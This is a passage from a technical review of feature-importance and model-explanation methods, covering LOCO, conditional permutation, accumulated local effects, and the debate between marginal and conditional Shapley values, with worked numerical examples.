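The retrained versions describe what a learning algorithm can achieve with and without a feature, rather than the behavior of one fitted model. This is useful to a scientist studying loan defaults but less useful to an auditor examining the model a bank actually uses.

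### What the other features cannot predict

Theorem 2 in Hooker and Mentch's paper explains why these measures give similar rankings. Suppose that a linear model has the coefficient $\hat\beta_j$ for feature $j$, and that the features depend on one another linearly. Let $\delta_{ij}$ be the residual in row $i$ after a regression predicts feature $j$ from all the others. Per row, and ignoring small estimation errors,

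$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = \hat\beta_j^2\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_{ij}^2, \qquad VI_j^{C} = 2\,\hat\beta_j^2\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{var}(x_{ij} \mid x_{i,-j}),$$

where $VI_j^C$ is the conditional permutation importance. In Theorem 1, which covers the free shuffle, the coefficient multiplies the feature's whole variance. Here it multiplies only the variance that the other features cannot predict.

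The factor of two arises because the old value and its replacement both vary around the same conditional mean, so their difference has twice the variance of either. This is also why the lender's 864 is twice 432. Hooker and Mentch give the same factor for the two relearning measures, but this appears to be a mistake. A linear model retrained with a column of noise gives that column a coefficient near zero, so it is almost the same as a model retrained without the column. The factor does not affect how features rank within any one measure.

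These measures don't rank the features in the order of their coefficients. In the ten-feature test with $\rho = 0.9$, $x_1$ has a conditional importance of 0.033 and $x_7$ has about 0.04, although the coefficient of $x_7$ is half that of $x_1$. Hooker and Mentch ran the conditional, dropping and relearning measures on samples of 200 rows, and all of them lowered the importance of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Apart from random variation, the measures agreed on the order of the features for forests, neural networks and linear models.

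This is called the compensation effect, and it is most severe for near-duplicate features. For example, suppose an office building has two thermometers on the same wall. Its cooling demand is $x_1 + x_2 + 0.3\,x_3$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two readings and $x_3$ is the number of people inside, which is independent of the temperature. Each feature has variance 1, and the correlation between the readings is 0.99.

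| Removed from the model | LOCO score |
|---|---|
| First thermometer | 0.02 |
| Second thermometer | 0.02 |
| Number of people | 0.09 |
| Both thermometers | 3.98 |

Dropping one thermometer barely reduces the variance that the model explains, because the other gives nearly the same reading. Dropping both because of their low scores would lose about 98% of that variance. The same can happen in a random forest when many combinations of features predict equally well. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations*, a study of transplant survival, cites a prostate cancer dataset in which Bradley Efron showed this for measurements of gene activity.

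### Scoring features in groups

Hooker and Mentch mention that an analyst could undo the effect by dividing each score by the variance that the other features cannot predict. This is exact only for linear models, so they prefer to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and then retrain. For two features that are independent of the rest, the LOCO score of the pair in a linear model is

$$\beta_1^2 s_1^2 + \beta_2^2 s_2^2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2\,\mathrm{cov}(x_1, x_2).$$

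The last term does not appear in either feature's own score, so the individual scores cannot reveal the importance of the pair.

Twenty features form 190 pairs and more than a million possible groups, so someone has to choose which ones to test, usually based on what the features measure. This is easy for two thermometers but much harder for a few thousand genes.

Grouping also doesn't help when two features cancel each other out. If two features had equal coefficients and a correlation of −0.99, even the pair would score only 0.02, because their sum hardly varies in the data. Both features would appear unimportant, although changing either one alone would change the output, which would matter to anyone who could later control them separately. Zhu and Apley use a similar case to argue against measures whose scores must add up to the variance of the predictions.

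### Accumulated local effects

Apley and Zhu proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) plots in 2020 as a replacement for partial dependence plots. The ALE curve of feature $j$ is

$$g_j(x) = \int_{x_{\min}}^{x} E\!\left[\frac{\partial f(X)}{\partial x_j} \,\Big|\, X_j = z\right] dz.$$

The derivative is the local effect, the change in the prediction for a very small change in the feature. At each value $z$, the formula averages this effect over cases that really have that value, and the integral adds up the averages from the lowest value to $x$. Subtracting the curve's mean centres it at zero.

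In practice, software divides the feature's range into intervals that contain about equally many rows. For a model that predicts rents, one interval might hold the flats between 60 and 80 square metres. The software computes the model's prediction for each of these flats with the area set to 60 and then to 80, leaving the other features unchanged, and subtracts the first prediction from the second. The average difference is the curve's rise over that interval. Because each flat's area stays within its interval, the model never has to predict the rent of a two-room flat of 65 square metres as if it had 200.

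Averaging differences also separates the effects of correlated features. If the prediction depends only on $x_1$, moving $x_2$ within an interval changes nothing, so the curve for $x_2$ is flat. An average of the plausible parts of the ICE curves would rise instead. The calculation needs two predictions per row for each feature, while partial dependence needs one per row for every point on its grid.

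The variance of the centred curve gives an importance score. In a linear model, this score is the squared coefficient times the feature's variance, regardless of how the features are correlated, so each thermometer would score 1 and the number of people 0.09. Zhu and Apley regard this as the right answer and object to conditional measures because such measures can rank an important feature below a trivial one.

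The averaged curve can hide interactions, since a feature that raises half the predictions and lowers the other half may have a flat curve. Zhu and Apley therefore also define scores that keep the local effects separate. They join one effect from each interval into a path, repeat this until every effect belongs to a path, and take the variance over all the paths. One version joins the lowest effect from each interval into one path, the next lowest into another, and so on. In jagged models such as forests, this can make noise look like interaction, because the lowest random jumps all end up in the same path. Another version avoids much of this problem by joining effects from rows whose other features are similar.

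One test compared importance scores from ALE, permutation importance and Shapley values with marginal replacement. It used 100 neural networks, each trained on a separate sample of 200 rows, with two features correlated at about 0.97 and an outcome of $x_1 + x_2^2$ plus noise. The two features should get nearly equal scores, and on average they did with all three methods. But relative to their means, the permutation and Shapley scores varied two to four times as much between networks as the ALE scores did, which matters to an analyst who trains only one network. In the worst case for Shapley values, $x_1$ scored 0.689 and $x_2$ scored 0.005. In the worst case for ALE, they scored 0.202 and 0.379.

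### Shuffling residuals after a Gaussian transformation

Borgonovo and colleagues developed a form of conditional permutation that needs neither bins nor retraining. It builds on conditional model reliance, which predicts a feature from all the others, shuffles the residuals between rows, and adds each residual to the predicted value of its new row. Most of the resulting values are plausible, but some fall outside the feature's range. If a feature runs from 0 to 1, a row with a predicted value of 0.95 can receive a residual of 0.1 and end up at 1.05.

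This version first converts every feature to normal scores by replacing each value with the standard normal quantile that matches its rank, so the median becomes zero. It then runs the regression and the shuffle on these scores and converts the results back into values of the original feature. Even an extreme score converts back to only the largest or smallest value in the data.

Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows have the same distribution as the real ones if the joint distribution is a Gaussian copula, meaning that the normal scores are jointly normal. This holds because, when variables are jointly normal, the residual from predicting one from the others is independent of those others, so any row can take any residual. They give a matching guarantee for a second method, which generates knockoffs from the normal scores. In the ten-feature test, which uses a Gaussian copula,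 both methods came close to the correct conditional importance for linear models and neural networks, while the results for forests varied more.

Real data may not satisfy the condition. In the earlier example of the sine and cosine of a random angle, the cosine is equally likely to be positive or negative for any given sine, so its predicted average is always zero. The residual is then the cosine itself, and shuffling it is the same as an unrestricted shuffle, which moves pairs off the circle.

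### Why the Boston regression extrapolates without bound

Borgonovo and colleagues used this residual shuffle to compute the restricted scores in the Boston Housing regression. The importance of the share of land zoned for large plots (ZN) fell from about 220 to 0.72, and that of the crime rate (CRIM) fell from about 95 to 0.65. The long tail of extreme predictions disappeared. The property tax rate (TAX) and access to motorways (RAD) now ranked highest.

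The regression has 78 pairwise products of its 13 features, but it was trained on only about 400 rows. Suppose that areas zoned for large plots (high ZN) have almost no crime (low CRIM). The product of ZN and CRIM is then near zero in every training row, and least squares can give it almost any coefficient without affecting the fit. If the coefficient is 0.05 and an area with a crime rate of 50 is given a ZN of 80, the product adds 200 to the prediction. House values in these data range only from 5 to 50, in thousands of dollars. Both values in the new row are ordinary for their columns, but the formula doesn't limit their product.

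A random forest averages training outcomes, so it cannot predict values outside their range. Its predictions for impossible areas can still be wrong, but by at most 45. The forest's highest-ranked features were the share of lower-status residents and the number of rooms. Borgonovo and colleagues describe the effect of extrapolation on the neural network as low too. The network's most important features did stay the same, but RAD's importance was about four times as large under the free shuffle as under the restricted one.

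They also computed SHAP values for the regression, using the version that ignores dependence between features. House 63 had a value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0, but its SHAP value for TAX was 448, which is too large to help anyone understand the prediction. All 13 scores had to add up to about −17, the gap between this prediction and the average one, so the other 12 had to total about −465. One of the fictitious versions of house 63 used to compute the score for TAX had a predicted value of about −1,000.

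The restricted scores are not enough to determine which features matter most. If the Gaussian copula described these data, the residual shuffle and the knockoffs should give about the same importance. For ZN, however, the residual shuffle gave 0.72 and the knockoffs gave 54. ZN is zero in almost three quarters of the areas, and a transformation to normal scores cannot represent so many ties well. The high scores of TAX and RAD are also puzzling. Their correlation is about 0.91, so the compensation effect should have lowered both. Each may hold information that the other lacks, or the restricted shuffle may still create combinations that do not occur.

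### The disagreement over ALE-based importance

Borgonovo and colleagues also tried to turn ALE plots into importance scores, but were much less satisfied with the results than Zhu and Apley. One score is half the average squared change in the prediction across a single interval. In the ten-feature test, its values and ranking were far from correct, and they conclude that it still suffers from extrapolation. The other score, which averages squared slopes, ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ level with $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, as if there were no correlation.

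Part of the disagreement comes from the definitions. For a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a coefficient of 1, the first score is $1/(2K^2)$ on a grid of $K$ equal intervals, or 0.005 with 10 intervals and 0.00005 with 100. Borgonovo and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the grid. Zhu and Apley add up the changes across the intervals before taking the variance, which gives about 0.083 on any reasonably fine grid. The poor result for the first score is therefore not evidence against Zhu and Apley's score.

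The two papers also judge scores against different standards. Borgonovo and colleagues compare every score with the conditional importance, which falls when features are correlated. For Zhu and Apley, the importance of a feature whose effect adds to the others is the variance of that effect, which correlation does not reduce. By their standard, ranking $x_1$ level with $x_3$ is correct. A mismatch with the conditional importance is not evidence of extrapolation, because an ALE score would not match it even if computed from the true formula, which extrapolates perfectly. Neither paper tests the other's preferred measure. Zhu and Apley leave conditional measures out of their experiments because they consider such measures unsuitable in principle.

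### What valid inference requires

A score computed from one sample needs a confidence interval or a test to support conclusions beyond that sample. Brian Williamson and colleagues published a widely used framework for doing this with LOCO in 2023. In *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) question one of its conditions, that the model's distance from the best possible predictor shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$ as the number of rows $n$ grows.

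At a rate of $n^{-1/4}$, halving the distance takes 16 times as many rows. For large neural networks with $d$ features, Paillard and colleagues cite typical rates slower than $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, and say that forests behave similarly. With 20 features, halving the distance at that rate would take about four million times as many rows. Real data often have a simpler hidden structure, which makes learning faster, but Paillard and colleagues still doubt that such models meet the condition.

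Without it, the error of a LOCO score depends mainly on how well the two models learned:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LOCO}}_j - \mathrm{LOCO}_j = \mathcal{E}_{-j} - \mathcal{E} + O_P(n^{-1/2}).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the full model's excess risk, which is its expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor, and $\mathcal{E}_{-j}$ is the same quantity for the model without feature $j$. The last term is sampling error. If the reduced model has slightly higher excess risk than the full model, an irrelevant feature gets a positive score, and with enough test rows that score becomes highly significant. This fits the tiny p-value for the noise feature in the LOCO example.

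The theory behind ordinary permutation importance assumes that every combination of feature values within the range has a probability density above some positive minimum, so that a model that is accurate on real rows is also accurate on shuffled ones. A single empty region, such as small loans with large repayments, violates this assumption. Conditional permutation does not need the assumption, but it needs an accurate sampler.

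To reduce the error in LOCO, Paillard and colleagues recommend training several models, averaging their predictions, and computing the importance of the combined model. The more common method, scoring each model and averaging the scores, does not reduce the excess risk. For $B$ models whose outputs have a correlation of $\rho$, combining the predictions multiplies the error from excess risk by $\rho + (1-\rho)/B$ under squared error. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 would cut this error to 55% of its original size. Conditional permutation gains much less, because it uses the same model before and after replacing the feature's values, so most of the excess risk already cancels.

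They tested this by predicting body mass index from blood proteins for 46,382 UK Biobank participants. Ten boosted-tree models together explained 62% of the variation, compared with 54% for the average single model. LOCO on the combined model assigned clear importance to two proteins that bind insulin-like growth factors and that earlier research links to fat mass. When they instead averaged the scores of the separate models, the error bars for these proteins largely overlapped zero. The method requires training ten models on the full set of features and ten more for every feature left out.

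### Software

Many users still encounter only permutation that ignores the dependence between features, because that is what most packages offer. Burk and colleagues compared the main R packages and several in Python, and found no R implementation of conditional permutation that works with any model. Their own package, xplainfi, adds one, along with LOCO, knockoffs, feature grouping and a choice of samplers. It also provides confidence intervals that correct for the overlap between repeated training samples, but they describe using these intervals with anything other than permutation importance as experimental. Users who test many features still have to correct the p-values for multiple testing.

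The sampler can change the result even when the measure is the same. Burk and colleagues computed conditional importance for the bike-sharing data with xplainfi and with the Python package fippy, using a sampler in each that assumes normally distributed features. Their results agreed for most features but not for the year and whether the day was a working day, which are categories stored as numbers. A sampler designed for categories would have suited these two features better, but the packages did not have one in common.

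## Marginal and conditional Shapley values

Conditional permutation and LOCO give a feature a low score when other features can replace it. Shapley values instead average a feature's contribution over all orders of adding the features. In some orders, the feature comes before its substitutes and, depending on the value function, can receive credit for the information it shares with them.

Marginal replacement, also called interventional or off-manifold, draws the missing values $X_{\bar S}$ from the data as a whole. Conditional replacement, also called observational or on-manifold, draws them only from cases that match the known values $x_S$. Both rules return the average prediction when no feature values are known and the actual prediction when all are known. Their scores therefore have the same total, but the rules can divide it differently among the features.

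### A feature that the model ignores

Suppose a model returns its first input, $f(x) = x_1$, and ignores its second. Both features are standard normal, and their correlation is 0.9. The input to explain is (1, 1), so the prediction is 1, while the average prediction is 0.

| Features available | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

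The two methods differ only in the row for $x_2$. Marginal replacement draws the missing $x_1$ from its whole distribution, which has mean 0. Conditional replacement draws it only from cases where $x_2$ is 1, and its mean in those cases is 0.9.

Under marginal replacement, $x_1$ adds 1 in either order and $x_2$ adds nothing, so the attributions are (1, 0). Under conditional replacement, $x_1$ adds 1 if it comes first but only 0.1 if it comes second, which averages to 0.55. The model doesn't use $x_2$, but $x_2$ still gets 0.45 because it adds 0.9 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second.

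Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional attributions for any linear model with two standardised features and correlation $\rho$:

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2), \qquad \phi_2 = \beta_2 x_2 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_1 x_2 - \beta_2 x_1).$$

The first term in each formula is the marginal attribution. The bracketed terms cancel when the two scores are added, so they only transfer credit from one feature to the other. Here the transfer is 0.45.

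### Two models that agree on every case

After merging two databases, a lender has each applicant's income in two columns, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are always equal. Both are measured in tens of thousands of euros above the average, so their means are zero. One model predicts $x_1$ and another predicts $11x_1 - 10x_2$. The two models agree on every applicant. For example, both predict 2 for an applicant at (2, 2).

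*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) notes that for a linear model, the marginal attribution is the coefficient times the feature's deviation from its mean, even when the features are dependent. The attributions are therefore (2, 0) for the first model and (22, −20) for the second. To compute (22, −20), the method combines this applicant's value for one feature with other applicants' values for the other. For example, if another applicant's value for the second feature is −2, the input is (2, −2) and the second model returns 42.

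Under conditional replacement, each column determines the other, so $v$ is 2 as soon as one column is available. Whichever feature comes first gets the full 2, and averaging over the two orders gives attributions of (1, 1) for both models.

No amount of data could show which of the two formulas is right, because any two coefficients that add up to 1 fit equally well. The choice therefore depends on the learning algorithm. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, would set each coefficient to about 0.5, and marginal replacement would then also give about (1, 1).

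### The case for marginal replacement

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the most detailed defence of marginal replacement. Its argument starts from the premise that the thing to explain is a computer program. A program's inputs always cause its output, even when the real-world outcome causes the features, as when a disease causes the symptoms that doctors use to predict it.

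They then distinguish the features of a real person or object from the values a user enters into the program. The two are normally the same, but a user can enter a different income without changing anybody's income. Because of this distinction, the argument doesn't depend on knowing what causes what in the world.

The next premise is that keeping the features in $S$ means intervening on the program: setting those inputs to the values $x_S$ and letting the others vary as they usually do. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, this is $do(X_S = x_S)$. An intervention on an input breaks its link to the other inputs, because its value no longer comes from the person, but leaves the links among those other inputs intact. It follows that

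$$E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],$$

which is marginal replacement. On this view, Lundberg and Lee had the wrong definition and the right approximation, and Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to discourage others from "improving" SHAP with better conditional estimates.

They also require that a feature the model doesn't use gets a score of zero. Conditional replacement breaks this rule in the first example above, even though a Shapley axiom seems to guarantee it. Janzing and colleagues explain that the axiom applies to $v$, not $f$. It gives zero to a player who never changes $v$, but here $v$ is the conditional expectation, which does change when $x_2$ is learned.

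In the first example, a user could carry out the intervention. Whatever number the user types in for $x_2$, the model still returns 1, and the attributions (1, 0) reflect this. However, the method evaluates the model at unusual inputs. When only $x_2$ is available, half of the draws have a negative $x_1$, compared with about 2% of real cases where $x_2$ is 1. This does no harm if the formula is known to be $x_1$, but a model that had learned from data might behave differently at these inputs.

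A user could also type different incomes into the lender's two columns. The scores 22 and −20 correctly show that the second model's output would then change sharply, which an engineer would want to know in case the databases stopped matching. For the applicant, however, the scores describe a situation that cannot arise, because a change in income changes both columns. The program's inputs can vary separately, but an explanation for the applicant may need to describe something other than the program.

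The experiments by Janzing and colleagues don't show whether marginal or conditional Shapley values are better. In each of 1,000 runs of one experiment, they picked four measurements at random from 561 smartphone-sensor features, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and compared the errors of marginal and conditional attributions. They defined the correct attribution as the coefficient times the feature's deviation from its mean. Marginal replacement computes exactly this for a linear model, so the experiment measures only how far apart the two definitions are.

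Rozenfeld extends the causal argument to criticize conditional Shapley values. For two features, he shows that conditional attributions are the average of the attributions under two causal assumptions, one that $x_1$ causes $x_2$ and one that $x_2$ causes $x_1$. In the first example, these attributions are (1, 0) and (0.1, 0.9), which average to (0.55, 0.45). He concludes that conditional replacement treats correlation as causation.

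This is a strong objection if a reader takes 0.45 to be the effect of $x_2$, but the number could instead be read as a measure of the information $x_2$ gives about the prediction. Rozenfeld also regards the problems of marginal replacement as practical, caused by sparse data or models that extrapolate poorly. The two income columns are a harder case, because data on more applicants would never help us choose between the formulas.

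### The case for conditional replacement

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) note that training constrains a model only where there are data, and assume that two models with the same outputs on all the data should get the same explanation. Conditional replacement meets this requirement because it evaluates a model only where there are data.

They also show how common such pairs of models are. If $n$ features can vary in only $d$ independent directions, they satisfy $n - d$ constraints, each of which can be written as an expression that equals zero for every real case. Adding these expressions to a model's inputs changes its formula but none of its predictions on the data. The lender's two columns satisfy the constraint $x_1 - x_2 = 0$, and adding ten times this expression to the first model gives the second. *InstaSHAP* (2025) similarly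 objects that marginal replacement overemphasises a model's algebraic structure compared with its statistical structure.

The income example satisfies both premises. The difference between (2, 0) and (22, −20) comes entirely from the model's behaviour on inputs that no applicant could have, and an arbitrary feature of the training algorithm may have produced it. An organisation could also exploit such off-distribution behaviour to mislead an auditor.

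The premises give less support to conditional values in the first example. Two normal features with a correlation of 0.9 satisfy no exact constraint, so enough data would determine the model at every combination of values. Avoiding rare inputs doesn't by itself justify crediting $x_2$ either, since accumulated local effects also avoid them and give $x_2$ a flat curve. Justifying the score of 0.45 requires the further premise that a feature deserves credit for the information it carries about features the model does use. Frye and colleagues accept this premise and describe conditional values as measuring dependence on each feature's information content.

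*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) reports another argument, that only the conditional approach is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. In the earlier example, all loans for 10,000 euros got a score of 10, so someone who knows only that a loan is for that amount should expect a 10. Conditional replacement gave this score, but marginal replacement gave 46. Defenders of the marginal version can reply that 46 is instead the score to expect from the program if someone set the loan amount by hand.

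Frye and colleagues tested marginal and conditional Shapley values on a problem with a known answer. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value, which made these points outliers. An isolation forest, a tree-based outlier detector, identified the outliers with 100% accuracy.

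An explanation counted as wrong if the five largest scores did not go to the first five features. With very little noise, a quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong, and at the highest noise level two thirds were. The error rate for conditional values was far lower. The marginal explanations failed because combining features from points with different hidden values created new outliers, which the detector flagged even when none of the five deviating features was available.

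An outlier detector is an especially hard test for marginal replacement because it is designed to react to unusual combinations of feature values. These error rates may be much lower for ordinary predictive models.

A further experiment shows that conditional values describe how much each feature adds to accuracy when models are retrained on different subsets of the features. Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict whether people had used LSD from their use of ten other drugs, then trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features. Shapley values based on the accuracy of these retrained forests agreed with the original forest's conditional values, averaged over the data.

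The reason is mathematical. If a classifier's output equals the true probability of the outcome given all the features, then the conditional $v(S)$ equals the true probability given the features in $S$. The conditional Shapley values of a very good model therefore show which features predict the outcome. This is useful to a scientist, but the values can reveal little about how this particular model works.

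Marginal Shapley values can misrepresent how a feature affects a model's accuracy. Frye and colleagues showed this with a small dataset. One feature could represent, for example, the severity of a disease, another the intensity of treatment, and the outcome death. Severe cases get more treatment, but at a given severity, treatment slightly lowers the risk of death. The average marginal value for treatment was negative, as if the feature made the model less accurate, because the calculation put too much weight on combinations such as intense treatment for a mild case. The conditional value was positive.

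### Why no method can satisfy both sides

The conflict is not limited to these two value functions, as a third model for the lender shows. This model, $f(x) = x_2$, also agrees with the other two on every applicant. If unused features must get zero and the scores must add up to 2, the attributions are (2, 0) for the model $x_1$ and (0, 2) for the model $x_2$. These attributions differ, which violates the requirement that models that agree on all the data get the same scores.

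When features duplicate each other, any method whose scores add up in this way must therefore violate one of the requirements, however accurately the scores are estimated. Marginal replacement can score two models differently even when they agree on the data, and conditional replacement can give nonzero scores to features the model doesn't use.

### One theorem and several Shapley values

The uniqueness theorem that supports SHAP takes the value function as given. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that the theorem therefore can't justify choosing one set of scores over another, since each way of turning a model into a game gives different scores that are unique for that game.

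They test conditional replacement against axioms that refer to the model itself. One example uses the model $100x_1 + x_2$ and data consisting of three equally common cases, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average prediction is about 67.3. The attribution of $x_2$ is 16.1 for the input (1, 0) and −7.9 for (1, 1). Raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 therefore raises the prediction from 100 to 101 but lowers the attribution of $x_2$ by 24. This happens because $x_2 = 0$ implies $x_1 = 1$ in these data, while $x_2 = 1$ leaves $x_1$ uncertain, so the average prediction is higher when $x_2 = 0$.

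They also claim that conditional attributions are not additive across models, meaning that the scores for the sum of two models can differ from the sum of the scores. This seems mistaken. The discrepancy in their example arises because they explain each model with one feature but the sum with two. If both features are available throughout, the scores are 11.25 for one model and 2 for the other, and the score for their sum is 13.25, as additivity requires.

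They also show that computing conditional expectations directly from the training rows can give all features equal scores, whatever the model. If each of the input's feature values appears in only one row, knowing any one of them identifies that row, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit. Averaging over the possible orders then makes the scores equal. In their diabetes data, with ten measurements for each of 442 patients, adding a tiny amount of noise was enough to produce this result. Any practical method must therefore smooth or model the data, and how it does so affects the scores.

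Sundararajan and Najmi recommend Baseline Shapley, which takes all missing values from one reference input. They prove that it is the only method satisfying a list of axioms about the model. One axiom is that unused features score zero, and another is that raising a feature's value cannot lower its score if the model never decreases in that feature. The user can choose the reference to suit the question. For example, if a rejected applicant's reference has the same age as the applicant, age gets a score of zero and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change.

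Averaging Baseline Shapley over references drawn from the data gives marginal replacement, so Baseline Shapley has the same difficulty with duplicate columns. With a reference of (0, 0), its attributions for the lender's two models are (2, 0) and (22, −20), as before.

### Adding a copy of an unused feature

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values a "catch-22". Apart from the difficulty of estimating conditional values, its main objection to them is that they depend on which features the analyst lists.

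In the first example, suppose the analyst adds $x_3$, an exact copy of the unused $x_2$, and the model is still $x_1$. In a third of the orders, $x_1$ comes first and adds 1. In the rest, it follows at least one of the copies and adds 0.1. Its score falls from 0.55 to 0.40, while $x_2$ and $x_3$ get 0.30 each. With nine copies of the unused feature, counting $x_2$ itself, the only feature the model uses would score 0.19. Marginal replacement gives $x_1$ a score of 1 in every case.

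Real datasets contain many features that nearly duplicate each other, such as the same quantity measured over different periods. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could give a sensitive feature different scores, depending on whether they also listed another feature that perfectly tracks it.

They object that the marginal version extrapolates, and show that this can happen even if the original measurements are independent. Analysts often build new features from old ones. If a model uses $x_1$, $x_2$ and their product $x_3$, keeping the first two and drawing $x_3$ from its marginal distribution almost always produces a triple in which $x_3 \neq x_1x_2$.

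Kumar and colleagues conclude that the Shapley framework is unsuitable as a general way to measure feature importance. Duplicate features are a serious concern for conditional values, but grouping known duplicates and scoring each group as one player would remove the simplest cases. The problem that constructed features cause for marginal values could also shrink if the analyst treated only the original measurements as players and recalculated the product whenever one of them changed.

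### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues propose choosing between marginal and conditional values according to the purpose of the explanation. Marginal values are "true to the model" and suit a loan applicant who wants to know how a bank's program reached its decision. Conditional values are "true to the data" and suit a biologist who uses the model only as a tool for learning about nature.

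For the loan case, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. Logistic regression is linear in the log odds, a rescaled form of the probability. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster when the features were ranked by marginal rather than conditional Shapley values.

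The result follows from the set-up because, in a linear model, setting a feature to its mean changes the output by exactly the feature's marginal attribution, so no other ranking could do better. The set-up also assumes that applicants can change one feature while everything else stays the same, which is often untrue. For instance, a person who closes several bank accounts may also change the total credit available to them.

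Even correct marginal Shapley values can be a poor guide to changing a feature. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one standard normal feature, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$. At $x = 1$ the prediction is 2 and the average prediction is 0, so $x$ gets a score of 2. Any change to $x$ would lower the prediction, because 2 is the maximum, but someone might infer from the score that raising $x$ would help.

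For the biological case, Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated a drug response by summing the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes and adding noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only one gene from a correlated group. If the lasso drops a gene that affects the response and keeps a correlated one that doesn't, marginal replacement gives the dropped gene a score of zero. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 true genes than ranking them by marginal values.

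Using a different model can have some of the same effect. Even marginal values shared credit among correlated genes when the model was an elastic net, a regression that tends to spread weight across correlated features. Changing the learning algorithm and changing the value function can thus partly replace each other, as with ridge regression and the lender's two income columns.

Chen and colleagues also fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to health survey data on 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. When they included it in the explanation, conditional Shapley values gave it some credit because it is correlated with features the model used, and gave the other features less. The researchers suggest that this could reveal when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers excluded. However, a nonzero score can show only that the excluded feature is associated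 with the predictions, not that the model causally relies on it.

Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, object to the slogan because conditional values depend on the model as well as the data. They prefer to say that marginal values explain the model and conditional values explain the result, meaning the model combined with the data.

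Gnasso takes a similar view in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). He develops confidence intervals for conditional importance but says it would be wrong to present the conditional version as the only defensible one, because the marginal and conditional versions estimate different quantities.

### Attempts at a middle way

Michiels and colleagues split each conditional value into a direct part, which comes from setting the feature while the distribution of the missing features stays the same, and a dependent part, which comes from what its value implies about the missing features. They illustrate the purpose of the split with the same formula in two settings. In the first, a court uses a model that predicts reoffending from a person's criminal record and does not use race, and the convict needs to see that race has no direct part. The second is a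 hospital model that predicts heart attacks from heart rate. It does not use obesity, but the patient may benefit from seeing that obesity gets credit, since losing weight could lower the heart rate.

The hospital interpretation requires obesity to affect heart rate, but a conditional value reflects only an association. Michiels and colleagues agree that causal relations would be more intuitive, but say that they are often unknown.

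Applying the split to the two worked examples gives these results:

| Model and input | Conditional attributions | Direct parts | Dependent parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ at (1, 1), correlation 0.9 | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.55, 0) | (0, 0.45) |
| $x_1$ at (2, 2), equal features | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| $11x_1 - 10x_2$ at (2, 2), equal features | (1, 1) | (11, −10) | (−10, 11) |

The direct part is useful because it is always zero for an unused feature. But for the duplicate columns, the direct parts differ between models that agree on all the data, because computing them requires the same impossible inputs as marginal replacement. The split shows both kinds of explanation, but each keeps its weakness.

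Other proposals reduce the influence of impossible inputs. In 2022 Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues introduced a value function that fills in missing values from a reference input, then multiplies the model's output by the probability density at the combined input, so combinations that rarely occur have almost no effect on the scores. A drawback is that the scores divide up the prediction weighted by the density at the input, rather than the prediction itself.

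In 2023 Muhammad Faaiz Taufiq, Patrick Blöbaum and Lenon Minorics proposed keeping the intervention but averaging only over inputs in a region where data are plentiful. Blöbaum and Minorics had co-written the original argument for marginal replacement. For the lender's columns, that region is the line where both incomes are equal, and both models get attributions of (1, 1).

Unused features can still get credit under this proposal, as the conflict between the two requirements implies. In the first example, suppose the region contains all points where $x_1$ is within two standard deviations of its average given $x_2$. When only $x_2 = 1$ is available, the permitted values of $x_1$ run from about 0.03 to 1.77 and average 0.70. The attributions are therefore (0.65, 0.35), between the marginal and conditional values. The result also depends on how the analyst sets the region's boundary.

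### Causal and asymmetric versions

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) agree that explanations should be about interventions, but reject the separation between a model's inputs and the real-world features they represent. For them, $do(X_S = x_S)$ changes the real features, and the features outside $S$ respond as they would in reality. They argue that marginal values ignore root causes, such as a genetic marker that affects a prediction only through other features.

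In their example, a model predicts bike rentals from temperature. The season affects the temperature, but the model doesn't use the season directly. Marginal replacement gives the same explanation for two 13-degree days, one in autumn and one in winter. The causal values for the two days differ because 13 degrees is warm for winter.

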